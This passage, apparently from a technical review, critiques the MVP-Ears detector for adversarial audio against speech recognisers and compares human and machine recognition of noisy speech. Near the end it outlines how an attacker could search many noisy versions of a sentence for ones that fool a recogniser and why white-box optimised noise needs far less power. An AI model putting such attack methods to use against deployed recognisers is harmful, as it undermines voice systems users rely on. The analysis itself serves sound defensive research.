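The 80% figure is hard to interpret because the paper attributes it only to "the ASR transcription results", without specifying a recogniser. It could be the target's word error rate, an average over all four recognisers, or a level that each of the four exceeded. The paper also doesn't specify whether every recording passed 80% or only the set as a whole. If only the target did badly, the experiment mostly exposed a weakness in one early recogniser, and Google and Amazon may have transcribed the same noisy recordings reasonably well. If all four did badly,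 the noise is a much more general attack, and the detector succeeded by comparing wrong transcripts with other wrong transcripts.

Other details are missing from the description as well:

- **The noise.** They don't give its type, or say whether they measured the SNR over the whole file, pauses included.
- **The listeners.** Zeng and colleagues report no listening test, so it isn't clear who found the speech recognisable, how many words they understood, or whether they had already read the sentences.
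- **The clean word error rate.** Without it, nobody can calculate how many of the errors the noise caused.
- **The exact defence rates.** "Higher than 90%" could mean 91% or 99%, and it could differ between auxiliaries.

Zeng and colleagues released their code, models and datasets in May 2019, and those files may fill some of these gaps. If they include the 118 noisy recordings, anybody can identify the noise by listening. Rerunning the whole experiment would be harder because two of the auxiliaries were commercial services. In *Artie Bias Corpus*, Meyer, Rauchenstein and colleagues (2020) tested an open version of DeepSpeech because companies update closed recognisers on an unknown schedule, which gives results on them "little lasting power".

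### Why the detector missed some of the noisy recordings

MVP-Ears is designed on the assumption that an attack affects only one recogniser. But random noise isn't aimed at any particular recogniser, and every recogniser receives the same damaged audio. If MVP-Ears detects noisy speech, this is at least partly because recognisers tend to make different mistakes when they fail.

The detector has no access to the correct text. Its decision depends only on how similar the transcripts are, which leads to some odd outcomes:

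| Target's transcript | Auxiliary's transcript | Detector's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Badly wrong | Correct | Flags the recording |
| Badly wrong | Badly wrong in a different way | Flags the recording |
| Badly wrong | Wrong in the same way | Misses it |
| Slightly wrong | Correct | Usually misses it |
| Correct | Badly wrong | Flags it, although the target made no mistake |

Zeng and colleagues say the defence rate was lower than for targeted attacks mainly because the word error rate was relatively small. It was above 80%, but a successful targeted attack usually replaces the whole sentence. When "I wish you wouldn't" becomes "A sight for sore eyes", the word error rate is 125%, and the target recogniser's transcript shares no words with a correct one. Noise can leave some words intact, though. If both recognisers get the same few words right, their transcripts are more similar, and Jaro-Winkler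 adds a bonus if those words come at the beginning.

The phonetic codes probably contribute too. Noise often makes a recogniser replace a word with one that sounds like it. This counts as a full error in the word error rate, but the difference can disappear when the software compares sounds, so a transcript can have a high word error rate and still look similar to the correct one.

The explanation is therefore plausible, but Zeng and colleagues don't test it. They could have done so by listing each recogniser's word error rate on the missed recordings. If the explanation is right, the target should have done better on the missed recordings than on the flagged ones. If the target did just as badly on both, the misses came from recognisers failing in the same way.

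Two recognisers can produce matching transcripts even when their word error rates are high. If both output nothing, each has a word error rate of 100%, and their transcripts are identical. Some Jaro-Winkler software scores two empty strings as 1 and some as 0, so MVP-Ears's decision could depend on which package it uses. Modern recognisers can also invent the same text, such as the "Thank you for watching" that Whisper-1 wrote for Mansoor and colleagues' speechless clips. If two recognisers from the same family both invented that phrase for a noisy recording, every word would be wrong, but MVP-Ears would score the transcripts as a perfect match.

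### The missing test on clean Common Voice recordings

The benign recordings came from LibriSpeech and the noisy ones from Common Voice. Zeng and colleagues don't report running the 118 Common Voice recordings through the detector without the noise. This is the most serious gap in the experiment, because some of those recordings might have triggered the detector anyway.

LibriSpeech was close to ideal material for DeepSpeech. According to *Using Deep Speech*, a December 2017 thread on Mozilla's forum, the first released model was trained on LibriSpeech and two collections of telephone conversations, Fisher and Switchboard. Mozilla's release notes give a word error rate on clean LibriSpeech recordings of 6.0% for *Deep Speech 0.1.0* and 5.6% for *Deep Speech 0.1.1*. Both figures are a little too low, because the language model's training data included some of the test data.

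Common Voice was much harder for DeepSpeech. Meyer and colleagues ran DeepSpeech 0.5.1, a later version trained on the same three collections, on unmodified Common Voice recordings. It got 21.5% of the characters wrong for speakers labeled as having a US accent. The word error rate was probably much higher, because one wrong character makes the whole word wrong. Meyer and colleagues had removed recordings that didn't match their text, so such mismatches can't explain much of the error.

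The commercial services also had higher error rates on Common Voice. A reply to tinok, in *Research comparisons of WER between official DeepSpeech model and commercial tools*, quotes measurements that Franck Dernoncourt made in March 2018. Google Cloud's word error rate was 12.3% on clean LibriSpeech and 23.3% on Common Voice. Across the six services in the list, which doesn't include Amazon, the error rate was 1.5 to 2.6 times as high on Common Voice. The original post, *Word error rate of existing ASR APIs on Common Voice*, points out that some services may have trained on Common Voice, so the gap could be even larger.

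This matters because the recognisers probably made different mistakes. In a 2019 thesis, Germann and Ulasik found that commercial cloud services beat an open-source recogniser in practically all domains, with Google, Microsoft and Amazon in the lead. DeepSpeech would then often have been wrong on clean Common Voice recordings that Google and Amazon transcribed correctly, and MVP-Ears flags that pattern. The Kaldi result shows how much the detector's performance drops when one of its recognisers transcribes benign speech poorly, and on Common Voice that recogniser may have been the target, DeepSpeech.

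A threshold that wrongly flags 5% of clean LibriSpeech recordings could flag far more of the clean Common Voice ones. Suppose the detector flagged 92% of the noisy recordings. The noise raised the figure by 87 percentage points if the detector also flagged 5% of the clean versions, but by only 52 if it flagged 40% of them. Noise this loud almost certainly made a large difference, and choosing US accents should have helped the recognisers on the clean audio, but we can't distinguish these two cases from the published figures.

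The same gap affects the word error rate. If the target already got a third of the words wrong on the clean recordings, which is possible given Meyer and colleagues' figure, then a large part of the 80% is not due to the noise.

Some of the reference texts may also have been wrong. On Common Voice, volunteers listen to a recording and vote on whether it matches the sentence, and two positive votes make it "valid". The "high-quality vote" in Zeng and colleagues' description presumably refers to this system, which would make it weak evidence of sound quality. Meyer and colleagues listened again to 1,903 valid recordings and rejected 167, or about 9%. At that rate, about 10 of the 118 recordings would have had an unreliable reference. This is only a rough estimate, because Meyer and colleagues often disagreed with one another about which recordings to reject. Bad references would inflate the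 word error rate but wouldn't affect the detector, which doesn't use them.

### Attacks and noisy rooms

Somebody talking to a phone next to a loud machine can produce the same kind of recording as this experiment. MVP-Ears can't distinguish an attacker's noise from the machine's, because it has only the transcripts, which don't match in either case. Zeng and colleagues call the noisy recordings adversarial, so flagging more than 90% of them counts as a high defence rate. It would be a false positive rate above 90% if the same recordings had come from ordinary users in noisy places.

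A system might still benefit from flagging them. If the transcript is mostly wrong, it makes sense for a voice assistant to ignore it and ask the user to repeat the command, whatever the cause. The experiment gives reasonable support for using MVP-Ears to check whether a transcript is reliable, but much less for using it to identify attackers, because there were no benign noisy recordings to compare with the supposedly adversarial ones.

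The 5% false positive rate would also be a problem in practice, because most alarms would be false if attacks were rare. If 10 of every 10,000 recordings were attacks and the detector caught 9 of them, it would also flag about 500 of the 9,990 benign recordings, so fewer than 2% of its alarms would be real. The 5% rate is for clean audiobook speech, and recordings from homes and streets would probably trigger more false alarms.

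### How precise the result can be

More than 90% of 118 recordings means at least 107, since 106 would be 89.8%. A sample this small leaves a fair amount of uncertainty about how the detector would do on other recordings of the same kind. The Wilson interval is a standard way to estimate it:

(p + z²/2n ± z · √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here n is 118, p is 107/118, or 0.907, and z is 1.96 for a 95% confidence interval, which runs from about 84% to 95%. If the detector flagged exactly 107 recordings, "higher than 90%" is true of the sample, but the long-run rate could easily be below 90%. If it flagged more, the interval would be higher, with a lower end of about 97% if it flagged all 118.

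If the true count was near 107, chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference from the targeted attacks, because the top of the interval is 95% and the lowest defence rate on targeted examples in the comparable test was 99.83%. But the two sets of recordings came from different collections, so the kind of attack isn't the only possible reason for the difference.

The real uncertainty is probably larger than the formula gives, because the formula assumes independent recordings and several may have come from the same volunteer. If Zeng and colleagues mixed the same noise file into every recording, the experiment tested only one example of noise, however many sentences it used. The good results with all three auxiliaries aren't three separate confirmations, because all three were tested with the same recordings and the same transcripts from the target.

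### What a repeat would need

The most useful addition, which would take little work, would be to run the same Common Voice recordings through every recogniser with and without the noise, then report the word error rate and the share of flagged recordings for both versions. Each recording would serve as its own control, so differences between LibriSpeech and Common Voice would no longer affect the comparison. The threshold should also be set using clean Common Voice recordings that are not in the test.

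A second set of benign recordings should come from people speaking in noisy places. If MVP-Ears flags these as often as the artificial mixtures, it is detecting difficult audio in general. Another useful test would compare MVP-Ears with a simple program that estimates the noise level, which at −6 dB might do just as well without running a second recogniser.

The researcher should test several types of noise at SNRs of, say, 20, 10, 0 and −6 dB to see whether the detector starts to flag recordings at the point where the target starts to fail, or well before it. The researcher should also use a different stretch of noise for each recording, state whether the SNR covers the pauses, and check that the louder mixtures don't exceed the largest value the file format can store, because cutting off the peaks adds distortion that the SNR doesn't account for.

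People who haven't seen the sentences should transcribe the same noisy recordings, and their transcripts should be scored by the same rules as the recognisers' transcripts. The listeners need to be new to the sentences because someone who already knows the text may recognise words that a new listener would not.

For each recording, the results should include every recogniser's transcript, its word error rate split into substitutions, deletions and insertions, and the similarity scores. Readers could then check whether the detector misses recordings because the target recogniser transcribed them fairly well or because two recognisers failed in the same way. The test should also include current recognisers, since DeepSpeech 0.1.0 dates from 2017. Estimating a defence rate of around 90% to within 2 percentage points would require about 860 recordings, roughly seven times as many as in the original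 experiment.

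## How recognisers and people cope with the same noise

Since Zeng and colleagues report no listening test, evidence that people can follow speech at −6 dB must come from other work. Hearing researchers have spent decades measuring how well people understand noisy speech, and a few recent studies have given listeners and recognisers the same recordings. In the 1990s, people understood noisy speech far better than recognisers did. The best recognisers now match or beat people on English in steady noise, although people still do better in echoing rooms and perhaps in some other languages.

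### Recognisers in noise before and after Whisper

*Speech recognition by machines and humans* (Lippmann, 1997) brought together the comparisons available at the time. In one of them, twelve listeners typed out Wall Street Journal sentences mixed with noise from a car travelling at about 60 miles per hour. They could replay the sentences, and they got roughly 1% of the words wrong even at 10 dB, the loudest noise in the test. A leading recogniser got 12.8% wrong at that level. Its developers had samples of the car noise without speech, and the software went through each sentence once to work out how the noise had shifted the frequency measurements it had learned from quiet speech, then again to recognise the words. Without this adaptation to the noise, machine error rates exceeded 40% at both 10 and 16 dB.

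The difference was even larger for spoken digits. Two listeners got less than 1% of them wrong in plain noise at 0 dB. The recognisers in the same study had error rates of about 2% in quiet, but at 0 dB these rose to 40% with the best noise adaptation and almost 100% without any. This study supports what Zeng and colleagues later claimed better than their own experiment does, because it measures both people and recognisers. However, a digit has only ten possible values, so a listener who catches a fragment of the word can usually identify it.

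Lippmann used the lowest published machine error rate for each collection of recordings, which favoured the machines because no single recogniser did that well on all of them. The experimenters also corrected listeners' spelling, which favoured the listeners and sometimes halved their error rate. Neither choice comes close to explaining a tenfold difference.

These recognisers had learned from quiet speech, so noisy speech produced measurements unlike any in their training data. Radford and colleagues addressed this in 2022 by training Whisper on 680,000 hours of varied audio from the internet. They then added white noise or pub noise to LibriSpeech recordings and compared Whisper with 14 other recognisers, most of them trained on LibriSpeech. Many of the others were more accurate when the noise was faint, at a signal-to-noise ratio of 40 dB. In pub noise at ratios below 10 dB, Whisper was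 more accurate than all the others. The test had no human listeners, so it did not show whether Whisper handled noise as well as people do.

### What people understand at −6 decibels

In *Intelligibility prediction for speech mixed with white Gaussian noise*, Graetzer and Hopkins (2021) tested 48 British listeners on sentences they had never heard before. The listeners sat in a quiet booth, heard twelve talkers through headphones at nine noise levels from −26 to 0 dB, and typed as many words as they could.

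Hearing researchers often summarise such results with the speech reception threshold, the SNR at which a listener gets half the words right. It was −4.1 dB for male talkers and −4.7 dB for female talkers. The median score was about 20% at −8 dB, and scores exceeded 80% at 0 dB. Graetzer and Hopkins didn't test −6 dB, but interpolating between their results at −8 and −5 dB gives about 40%. They marked generously, accepting words that sound the same and many missing endings, and they didn't score "a" and "the". Under the usual scoring rules, these listeners would probably have had a word error rate of around 60% at −6 dB.

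People recognise words in noise better when they have fewer to choose from. A matrix test uses five-word sentences with a fixed pattern and a small set of words for each position. *Predictors of Speech-in-Noise Understanding in a Population of Occupationally Noise-Exposed Individuals* describes the French version, which has ten options for each position and sentences such as "Jean Luc ramène trois vélos roses" (Jean Luc brings back three pink bicycles). The normal threshold for this version is −6 dB. The French and German versions use speech-shaped noise, according to *Improved Speech in Noise Perception in the Elderly*. For Arabic, *Applicability and Normative Data for an Arabic Matrix Sentence Test* gives a mean threshold of −7.2 dB with fixed test lists and −6.7 dB when the test adjusts the noise to the listener's answers.

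The Arabic study also measured how quickly scores change near the threshold, which was 13.3 percentage points per decibel. An S-shaped curve is the usual way to extend this to other levels:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−4s · (SNR − SRT)))

Here p is the share of words the listener gets right, SRT is the speech reception threshold, and s is the slope at the threshold, 0.133 in this case. At −6 dB, the formula gives 65% with a threshold of −7.2 dB and 59% with a threshold of −6.7 dB.

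| Listening test | Speech reception threshold | Words right at −6 dB |
|---|---|---|
| British English sentences in white noise | −4.1 to −4.7 dB | about 40% |
| French matrix test | −6 dB | 50% |
| Arabic matrix test | −6.7 to −7.2 dB | about 59–65% |

The curve is steep, so a few decibels make a large difference to how many words people recognise. For the Arabic lists, it gives 98% correct at 0 dB. This fits older studies cited by Lippmann, in which people misheard under 2% of the words in sentences in speech-shaped noise at levels down to 0 dB. At −6 dB, the same listeners would miss about a third of the words.

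At −6 dB, listeners in these tests missed between a third and three fifths of the speech. If Zeng and colleagues' recogniser got 80% of the words wrong, listeners would have done better by perhaps 20 to 45 percentage points. That difference is real, but much smaller than "people could still recognise the speech" suggests.

Zeng and colleagues' noisy recordings may have been easier to understand than those in Graetzer and Hopkins's tests. Graetzer and Hopkins set the SNR from the level of the speech while the person was talking. If Zeng and colleagues measured it over whole files and half of each file was silence, the SNR during speech was about −3 dB, where Graetzer and Hopkins's listeners would have got nearly 60% of the words right. The type of noise matters too. White noise can hide consonants more effectively than speech-shaped noise does, and noise that rises and falls leaves brief gaps,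 which hearing researchers call glimpses, when a listener can catch part of a word. Even in steady noise at −23 and −26 dB, Graetzer and Hopkins's listeners occasionally caught a word, typically a short, stressed one near the beginning of the sentence.

Scores also depend on the talker and the listener. In Graetzer and Hopkins's tests, scores at the same noise level varied by at least 40 percentage points between −8 and 0 dB. Someone with good hearing listening to a clear talker might follow a −6 dB recording that most people couldn't.

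### How large the gap has to be

The formula also gives how much worse than people a recogniser must be for the original claim to hold. Suppose people can follow the speech if they get 80% of the words right, and the recogniser fails if it gets only 20% right. Listeners reach 80% about 2.6 dB above their threshold. If the recogniser's curve is equally steep, it drops to 20% about 2.6 dB below its own threshold, so its threshold must be about 5 dB higher than the listeners'. This figure is rough, since it ignores inserted words and a flatter curve would require a larger difference.

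Even with a gap of that size, the claim would be true at −6 dB only if the listeners had a threshold of about −8.6 dB, which is lower than in any of the three tests above. At a milder level, such as −3 dB, the conditions for the claim are much easier to meet.

### Listeners against current English recognisers

Two studies from 2024 gave the first strong signs that people no longer outperformed recognisers in noise. *Automatic recognition of second language speech-in-noise* (Kim, Chernyak and colleagues, 2024) tested four recognisers on English spoken by second-language speakers. Only Whisper performed as well as the human listeners or better.

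Patman and Chodroff (2024), in *Speech recognition in adverse conditions by humans and machines*, tested native British listeners, two sizes of Whisper and two sizes of wav2vec 2.0, a recogniser from Meta. They used speech-shaped noise and pub noise at several SNRs, and some of the talkers wore a cotton face mask. According to the University of Zurich's account of the work, *Automatic Speech Recognition on Par with Humans in Noisy Conditions*, people generally did better than the recognisers, except for Whisper large-v3. That model significantly outperformed people in every condition except pub noise, where the two were level.

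The sentences came without context, and each word was hard to guess from those before it. This makes the result more impressive, because a recogniser with a strong language model could otherwise have filled in missing words by predicting likely sentences. Whisper large-v3 still had far more training data, with more than 500 years of audio compared with 40 days of labelled English for wav2vec 2.0.

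Pub noise may be harder for Whisper than speech-shaped noise, which contains no words, because Whisper has to separate the target speech from other voices and the noise changes from moment to moment. Listeners can also use the quieter moments to hear the target speech. Even so, a tie in pub noise is far from the 5 dB gap that Zeng and colleagues' claim would require.

de Oliveira and colleagues provide the most useful recent numbers because they tested seven recognisers alongside people. They asked 20 participants from diverse backgrounds to transcribe English recordings at SNRs from −2.5 to 10 dB. The recordings averaged 11 seconds and contained several loosely connected sentences. Participants could pause and replay them, and marked anything they couldn't understand. Word accuracy (100% minus WER) came out as follows for people and six of the recognisers:

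| Listener or recogniser | Clean speech | Noisy speech | Percentage points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 95.1% | 85.6% | 9.5 |
| QuartzNet | 94.6% | 58.2% | 36.4 |
| wav2vec 2.0 large | 96.1% | 70.2% | 25.9 |
| Whisper base, English-only | 97.0% | 85.9% | 11.1 |
| Distil-Whisper large-v3 | 98.1% | 93.4% | 4.7 |
| Whisper large-v3 turbo | 98.1% | 94.1% | 4.0 |
| Parakeet TDT v2 | 97.0% | 95.0% | 2.0 |

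On clean speech, the recognisers are within 3.5 points of each other, so those scores alone give no reason to expect the differences in noise. On the noisy recordings, QuartzNet's error rate was almost three times that of people, while Parakeet, a transducer from NVIDIA, made about a third as many errors as people did.

Training data seems to explain more of this than size does. The Whisper base model is much smaller than wav2vec 2.0 large, yet it was 15.7 points more accurate in noise. Whisper and Parakeet were both trained on very large collections that included noisy recordings; Parakeet's had about 120,000 hours of English. QuartzNet and wav2vec 2.0 are the only two CTC recognisers in the comparison, and de Oliveira and colleagues ran them without a separate language model. Their design may also have contributed to the difference, but the experiment can't separate its effect from that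 of the training data.

The human scores need some caution because they come from only 60 transcripts of noisy recordings, three per participant. Participants also got 4.9% of the words wrong on clean audio, so some of their errors probably came from typing or from remembering long passages. Comparing the losses in the last column partly corrects for this, and Parakeet still does much better. However, the noise was milder than −6 dB, and a recogniser that does well at 0 dB can fail rapidly a few decibels lower.

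De Oliveira and colleagues also tried removing the noise with five enhancement programs. The best one raised QuartzNet's accuracy to 72.7% and wav2vec 2.0's to 81.1%, but lowered people's from 85.6% to 81.2% and Parakeet's from 95.0% to 89.8%. Enhancement programs remove some of the speech along with the noise and add distortion. People, and recognisers that have already learned to handle noise, apparently do better with the original recording. A noise filter is therefore a reasonable precaution for an older recogniser but could make a current one less accurate.

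Recognisers also tended to have trouble with the same recordings as people. Across clean, noisy and enhanced clips, the correlation between a recogniser's accuracy and people's was 0.87 for Distil-Whisper and 0.74 for QuartzNet. This makes random noise a weaker attack, because many of the recordings that a modern recogniser gets wrong are also hard for listeners.

DeepSpeech 0.1.0, the target in the 2019 experiment, was a CTC recogniser trained mostly on audiobooks and telephone calls, so it is more like QuartzNet than Parakeet. It could plausibly have failed on recordings that people partly understood, but we can infer little from that about Parakeet or the larger Whisper models.

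### Echoing rooms and other languages

The results for English don't hold in every setting. *Hearing deficits of transformer-based ASR for anechoic and spatial signals* (Hoffner, Weihe and colleagues, 2025) evaluated Whisper on sentence tests that audiologists use to diagnose hearing loss. On unpredictable American English sentences without echoes, the largest model had a threshold that would count as mild hearing impairment in a person. Its threshold on German was 4.9 dB worse.

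At the slope of the Arabic test, a shift of 4.9 dB would reduce a score of 50% to about 7%. A recogniser's curve may be flatter, but the difference between languages is still large. Hoffner and colleagues also estimated that the same model could outperform people with normal hearing on American English without echoes. They based this estimate on the difference between the languages, so it is weaker evidence than a direct comparison, and it is hard to reconcile with the mild impairment they measured on unpredictable sentences. Predictability probably matters here, because Whisper can use its knowledge of likely text on predictable sentences and depends more on the sound for others.

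The gap between people and Whisper reached at least 5.9 dB for German speech in reverberant (strongly echoing) rooms, which passes the rough 5 dB test. If both curves had the slope from the Arabic study, listeners would get about 83% of the words right at the midpoint between the two thresholds, and Whisper about 17%. Echoes could flatten the curves and reduce this contrast, but the German result is the strongest recent evidence for the kind of difference that Zeng and colleagues described.

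Part of the human advantage in a room may come from having two ears. People can use small differences between what each ear hears to separate a voice from noise in another direction, and Hoffner and colleagues placed their noise at particular locations. Whisper receives a single audio channel. Zeng and colleagues mixed their noise with existing recordings, so their listeners wouldn't have had this advantage.

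In *Speech recognition in adverse conditions*, Katkov, Liotta and Vietti (2026) reached an apparently different conclusion about German. They tested Whisper, QuartzNet and Conformer-based recognisers on Common Voice recordings with white noise and noise recorded in offices, cafés and traffic. Performance was more stable on German and Italian than on English. They suggest this may be because spelling follows pronunciation more closely in German and Italian.

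Both findings can be true. A recogniser can lose fewer additional words as the noise increases and still have a worse threshold if it made more errors to begin with or the sentences were harder. Katkov and colleagues tested several kinds of recogniser on ordinary volunteer recordings, whereas Hoffner and colleagues compared Whisper with people on clinical material. The second comparison is more relevant to whether people cope better than the machine.

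Katkov and colleagues also calculated how much of the speech remained audible in each part of the spectrogram. This helps with very loud noise, where a recogniser may fail because almost none of the speech is left. If people can't hear the speech either, it makes no sense to call the recording an adversarial example. In the team's tests, larger models were generally more robust, but no model size eliminated the problem.

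### The Arabic comparison down to −10 decibels

Aldholmi (2026), in *Mapping ASR systems onto the human auditory spectrum*, went below −6 dB with both people and recognisers. He mixed 40 Arabic sentences, half of them commands and half questions, with the sound of passengers boarding an aircraft. The listeners were 20 sighted people with normal hearing, 10 blind people, and 10 people with hearing loss who took off their hearing aids for the test. The recognisers were Whisper and a commercial service called TurboScribe. These are the published word error rates:

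| Listener or recogniser | +10 dB | +5 dB | −5 dB | −10 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind listeners | 2% | 5% | 10% | 15% |
| Sighted listeners | 5% | 12% | 25% | 40% |
| Listeners with hearing loss | 20% | 35% | 55% | 75% |
| Whisper | 6% | 15% | 30% | 45% |
| TurboScribe | 8% | 18% | 35% | 50% |

At −5 dB, Whisper's error rate was 30%, and sighted listeners did only 5 points better. Across all the noise levels, Aldholmi found no statistically significant difference between sighted listeners and the recognisers. Whisper's error rate stayed below 50% even when the noise had ten times the power of the speech. Both Whisper figures are well below the 80% in the 2019 experiment.

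The overall figures conflict with the separate results for commands and questions. Since there were 20 of each, an overall error rate should normally fall between the two. At −10 dB, Whisper's rates were 25% on commands and 20% on questions, yet its overall rate is 45%, which is their sum. Sighted listeners had rates of 32% and 18%, but their overall rate is 40%, which is neither the sum nor the average. Averaging the separate rates gives 22.5% for Whisper and 25% for sighted listeners, which reverses their order. The study is good evidence that errors increased with noise and that Whisper was fairly close to sighted listeners, but it can't show which of them was better at −10 dB.

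Replaying the recordings probably helped people a lot. Aldholmi let them hear each sentence as often as they liked because the recognisers had access to the complete file. His sighted listeners got 60% of words right at −10 dB, according to the published figures, compared with about 18% expected from the Arabic matrix test's curve. The sentences and noise also differed, so replays may not explain the whole gap, but people who hear a voice command only once would probably do worse than his participants.

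The results also depend heavily on who is listening. Blind listeners got 90% of the words right at −5 dB, so a recording that Whisper failed to transcribe at that level would be a convincing adversarial example for them. Listeners with hearing loss got fewer than half right and did worse than both recognisers. The groups were small and differed in age, so the exact differences are uncertain. Still, an attack study needs to specify which people can understand its recordings.

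### A test in which people were far ahead

*Moravec's Paradox* (Noever and McKee, 2025) seems to contradict the claim that recognisers have caught up with people. It introduces an "auditory Turing test". Nine volunteers solved 52% of its audio challenges on average, while the best model, a version of GPT-4 that accepts audio, solved 6.9%.

Most of the difference from the other studies comes from the task. The challenges resemble audio CAPTCHAs, puzzles that websites use to keep out automated programs. Some have several people talking at once, and others have reversed speech, stretched sounds or ambiguous words. In the clips with several voices, the recogniser often transcribed the louder person or switched between speakers. A listener can choose to follow one voice, but a standard recogniser has no instruction to do so. This is a weakness, but a different one from failing to recognise a single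 talker's speech through noise.

The results also depend on which models were tested. Noever and McKee name only the tiny, base and small versions of Whisper and the one available through OpenAI's online service, so the test may not have included large-v3. They ran seven models on 131 clips each, 917 tests in total. Two models didn't solve a single clip. The paper's summary lists 262 tests "with errors", which is exactly the number of tests run on two models, so those two may have failed for technical reasons rather than because they transcribed the audio wrongly.

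The human results are also less clear than the headline comparison suggests. Volunteers solved 52% of the challenges on average, with a 95% confidence interval of 40% to 64%, and individual scores ranged from 30% to 83%. Elsewhere in the paper, Noever and McKee describe human performance as "near-perfect", which conflicts with that average. They also report that people recognised 80% of key words at 0 dB, close to Graetzer and Hopkins's result, and that a recogniser had error rates above 80% in heavy noise. Those figures would support a large gap between people and recognisers if they came from the same recordings, but the paper doesn't name the recogniser or give the SNR at which it failed.

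Noever and McKee show that people can solve listening puzzles that current models can't. Their results don't outweigh the direct comparisons of speech in noise, which used more listeners, stronger recognisers and known SNRs.

### How errors and confidence change as the noise gets louder

Huo, Zhang and Tang (2025), in *Identifying and Calibrating Overconfidence in Noisy Speech Recognition*, measured Whisper's English-only medium model in much smaller steps. They mixed 400 sentences with noise at every whole decibel from +10 to −18. The speech-shaped noise rose and fell like speech but contained no words.

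Whisper's word error rate began to rise rapidly below 0 dB, so a difference of a few decibels can matter as much for a recogniser as for people. A test at −6 dB falls in the range where small changes in the set-up have large effects. Huo and colleagues removed obvious hallucinations (text unrelated to the audio) before calculating the error rate. This made sense for their study, but their curve probably underestimates how badly Whisper fails for users in the loudest noise.

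The study mainly examined whether Whisper's confidence gives any warning of its mistakes. Its confidence in each token, a word or part of a word, was the probability its decoder assigned to it. Between −18 and −5 dB, 11.1% of all tokens were wrong despite a confidence of at least 0.7, compared with 5.0% above 5 dB.

Whisper's confidence matched its accuracy reasonably well until somewhere between −5 and −10 dB, well after the error rate had started to climb. At −6 dB, Whisper may therefore make many mistakes while its confidence still gives some indication of where they are, but in louder noise its confidence becomes unreliable.

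An application could use the raw confidence to reject doubtful words, but it is a crude filter. Over the loudest part of the range, the equal error rate was 28.8%, meaning that at the threshold where the two error rates match, the filter accepted 28.8% of the wrong tokens and rejected 28.8% of the correct ones.

Huo and colleagues improved the confidence values with temperature scaling. The decoder first gives each candidate token a raw score x, and the software divides these scores by a number T before converting them into probabilities:

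p_k = exp(x_k / T) / Σ_j exp(x_j / T)

When T is above 1, the probabilities become more even, but the most likely token stays the same. For example, if three tokens have scores of 3, 1 and 0, the first has a probability of 84% when T is 1 and 63% when T is 2. The researchers trained a small network to identify tokens for which Whisper's confidence was probably too high, and adjusted only those. The share of wrong tokens with high confidence fell from 11.1% to 6.6%. The method reduces Whisper's overconfidence but doesn't correct any words. The equal error rate hardly changed, so the confidence scores didn't become much better at separating right tokens from wrong ones.

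### Gaps, gibberish and invented sentences

People and recognisers with similar scores can produce very different transcripts. According to UZH, Patman and Chodroff's listeners almost always wrote grammatical English but often left fragments when they missed part of a sentence. In the hardest conditions, wav2vec 2.0 frequently produced gibberish. Whisper usually produced complete, grammatical sentences, and was more likely to fill the gaps with completely wrong information.

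This fits how the recognisers work. CTC labels each frame independently, so damaged audio can produce strings of letters that aren't words. Whisper's decoder can fall back on likely text when the audio provides little evidence.

Aldholmi found the same contrast between leaving words out and making them up. Missing words were the most common type of error for all three groups of listeners but the least common for Whisper and TurboScribe, which more often replaced words or added new ones. The order of the error types was the opposite for people and machines, though the exact rates are doubtful because Whisper's rates for the three types add up to 44%, far above the 24% average of its published error rates.

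About three quarters of the function words that sighted listeners left out were quantifiers and conjunctions, such as "all" and "and", while the recognisers' omissions were spread across articles, prepositions and pronouns too. Aldholmi suggests that people leave out words they can reconstruct from context, though he didn't test this directly. People also understood questions better than commands, possibly because of the change in pitch, while the recognisers showed no significant difference.

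De Oliveira and colleagues saw a similar pattern in speech processed by enhancement software. The recognisers' most common errors were substitutions. The Whisper models left out the fewest words but inserted the most when the original noise was loud.

Word error rate doesn't show much of this difference. If somebody says "the boat left before dawn", a listener who writes "boat left … dawn" gets the same 40% error rate as a recogniser that writes "the boat left the dock".

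The scoring also slightly favours guessing. A wrong guess adds no more errors than leaving the word out, as long as it doesn't add extra words, and a correct guess removes an error. De Oliveira and colleagues told their participants to mark speech they couldn't understand, so some of the recognisers' lead may come from guessing rather than from recognising speech better. Guessing can't explain the whole difference of over 9 points between Parakeet and people, but it could matter in closer comparisons such as the pub noise test.

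People and recognisers can have similar average scores but understand different words. Kim and colleagues found that Whisper's transcripts differed substantially from people's, especially in louder noise, even though its accuracy was as high or higher. The correlation of 0.87 for Distil-Whisper also leaves about a quarter of the variation between clips unexplained. People can therefore probably understand some noisy recordings that the recogniser gets badly wrong, even when the recogniser does better on average. An attacker could look for such recordings by making many noisy versions of a sentence, running a recogniser on each one and keeping the few that work. The noise would then no longer be entirely random, because the attacker would have selected it for its effect on that recogniser.

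## Random noise compared with noise optimised against a recogniser

An attacker who makes many noisy versions of a sentence and keeps the few that work is still relying on luck. With white-box access, the attacker can instead compute noise that raises the recogniser's error. This noise can be tens of decibels quieter than random noise that raises the error by the same amount. Much of the difference comes from geometry and can be explained with a very simple classifier.

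### Why random noise is inefficient

Let x be a recording with d samples. A linear classifier multiplies each sample by a weight and adds up the results:

f(x) = w · x + b

Here w is the list of weights and b is a constant. The classifier chooses one class if the score f(x) is positive and another if it is negative. If the score is positive, an added signal δ changes the decision when it lowers the score by at least f(x). The size of δ, written ‖δ‖, is the square root of the sum of its squared samples, so doubling its amplitude doubles its size.

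1. **The best perturbation.** A signal of a given size lowers the score most when it points exactly against the weights, and it then lowers the score by ‖w‖ · ‖δ‖. The smallest signal that changes the decision therefore has size r = f(x) / ‖w‖.
2. **Random noise.** Let v be a random direction of size 1, and let the noise be t · v. The squares of the d values in v add up to 1, so each averages 1/d. As a result, w · v is typically only about ‖w‖ / √d, and the noise changes the score by about t · ‖w‖ / √d.
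3. **The comparison.** Setting that change equal to f(x) gives t = √d · r.

Random noise therefore has to be about √d times as large as the best perturbation to have the same effect. Some of its samples lower the score and others raise it, so most of their effects cancel out, whereas every sample in the best perturbation lowers the score.

Five seconds of audio at 16,000 samples per second gives d = 80,000, so √d is about 283. Random noise then needs about 283 times the amplitude of the best perturbation, or 80,000 times its power, which is 49 dB more. If the best perturbation had an SNR of 50 dB, random noise would have to be almost as loud as the speech.

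The factor of √d is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. Random noise exactly √d times as large as the best perturbation changes the decision about 16% of the time, because half of all random noises push the score the wrong way and many others push it too weakly. With two classes, random noise can never succeed more than half the time, however loud it is.

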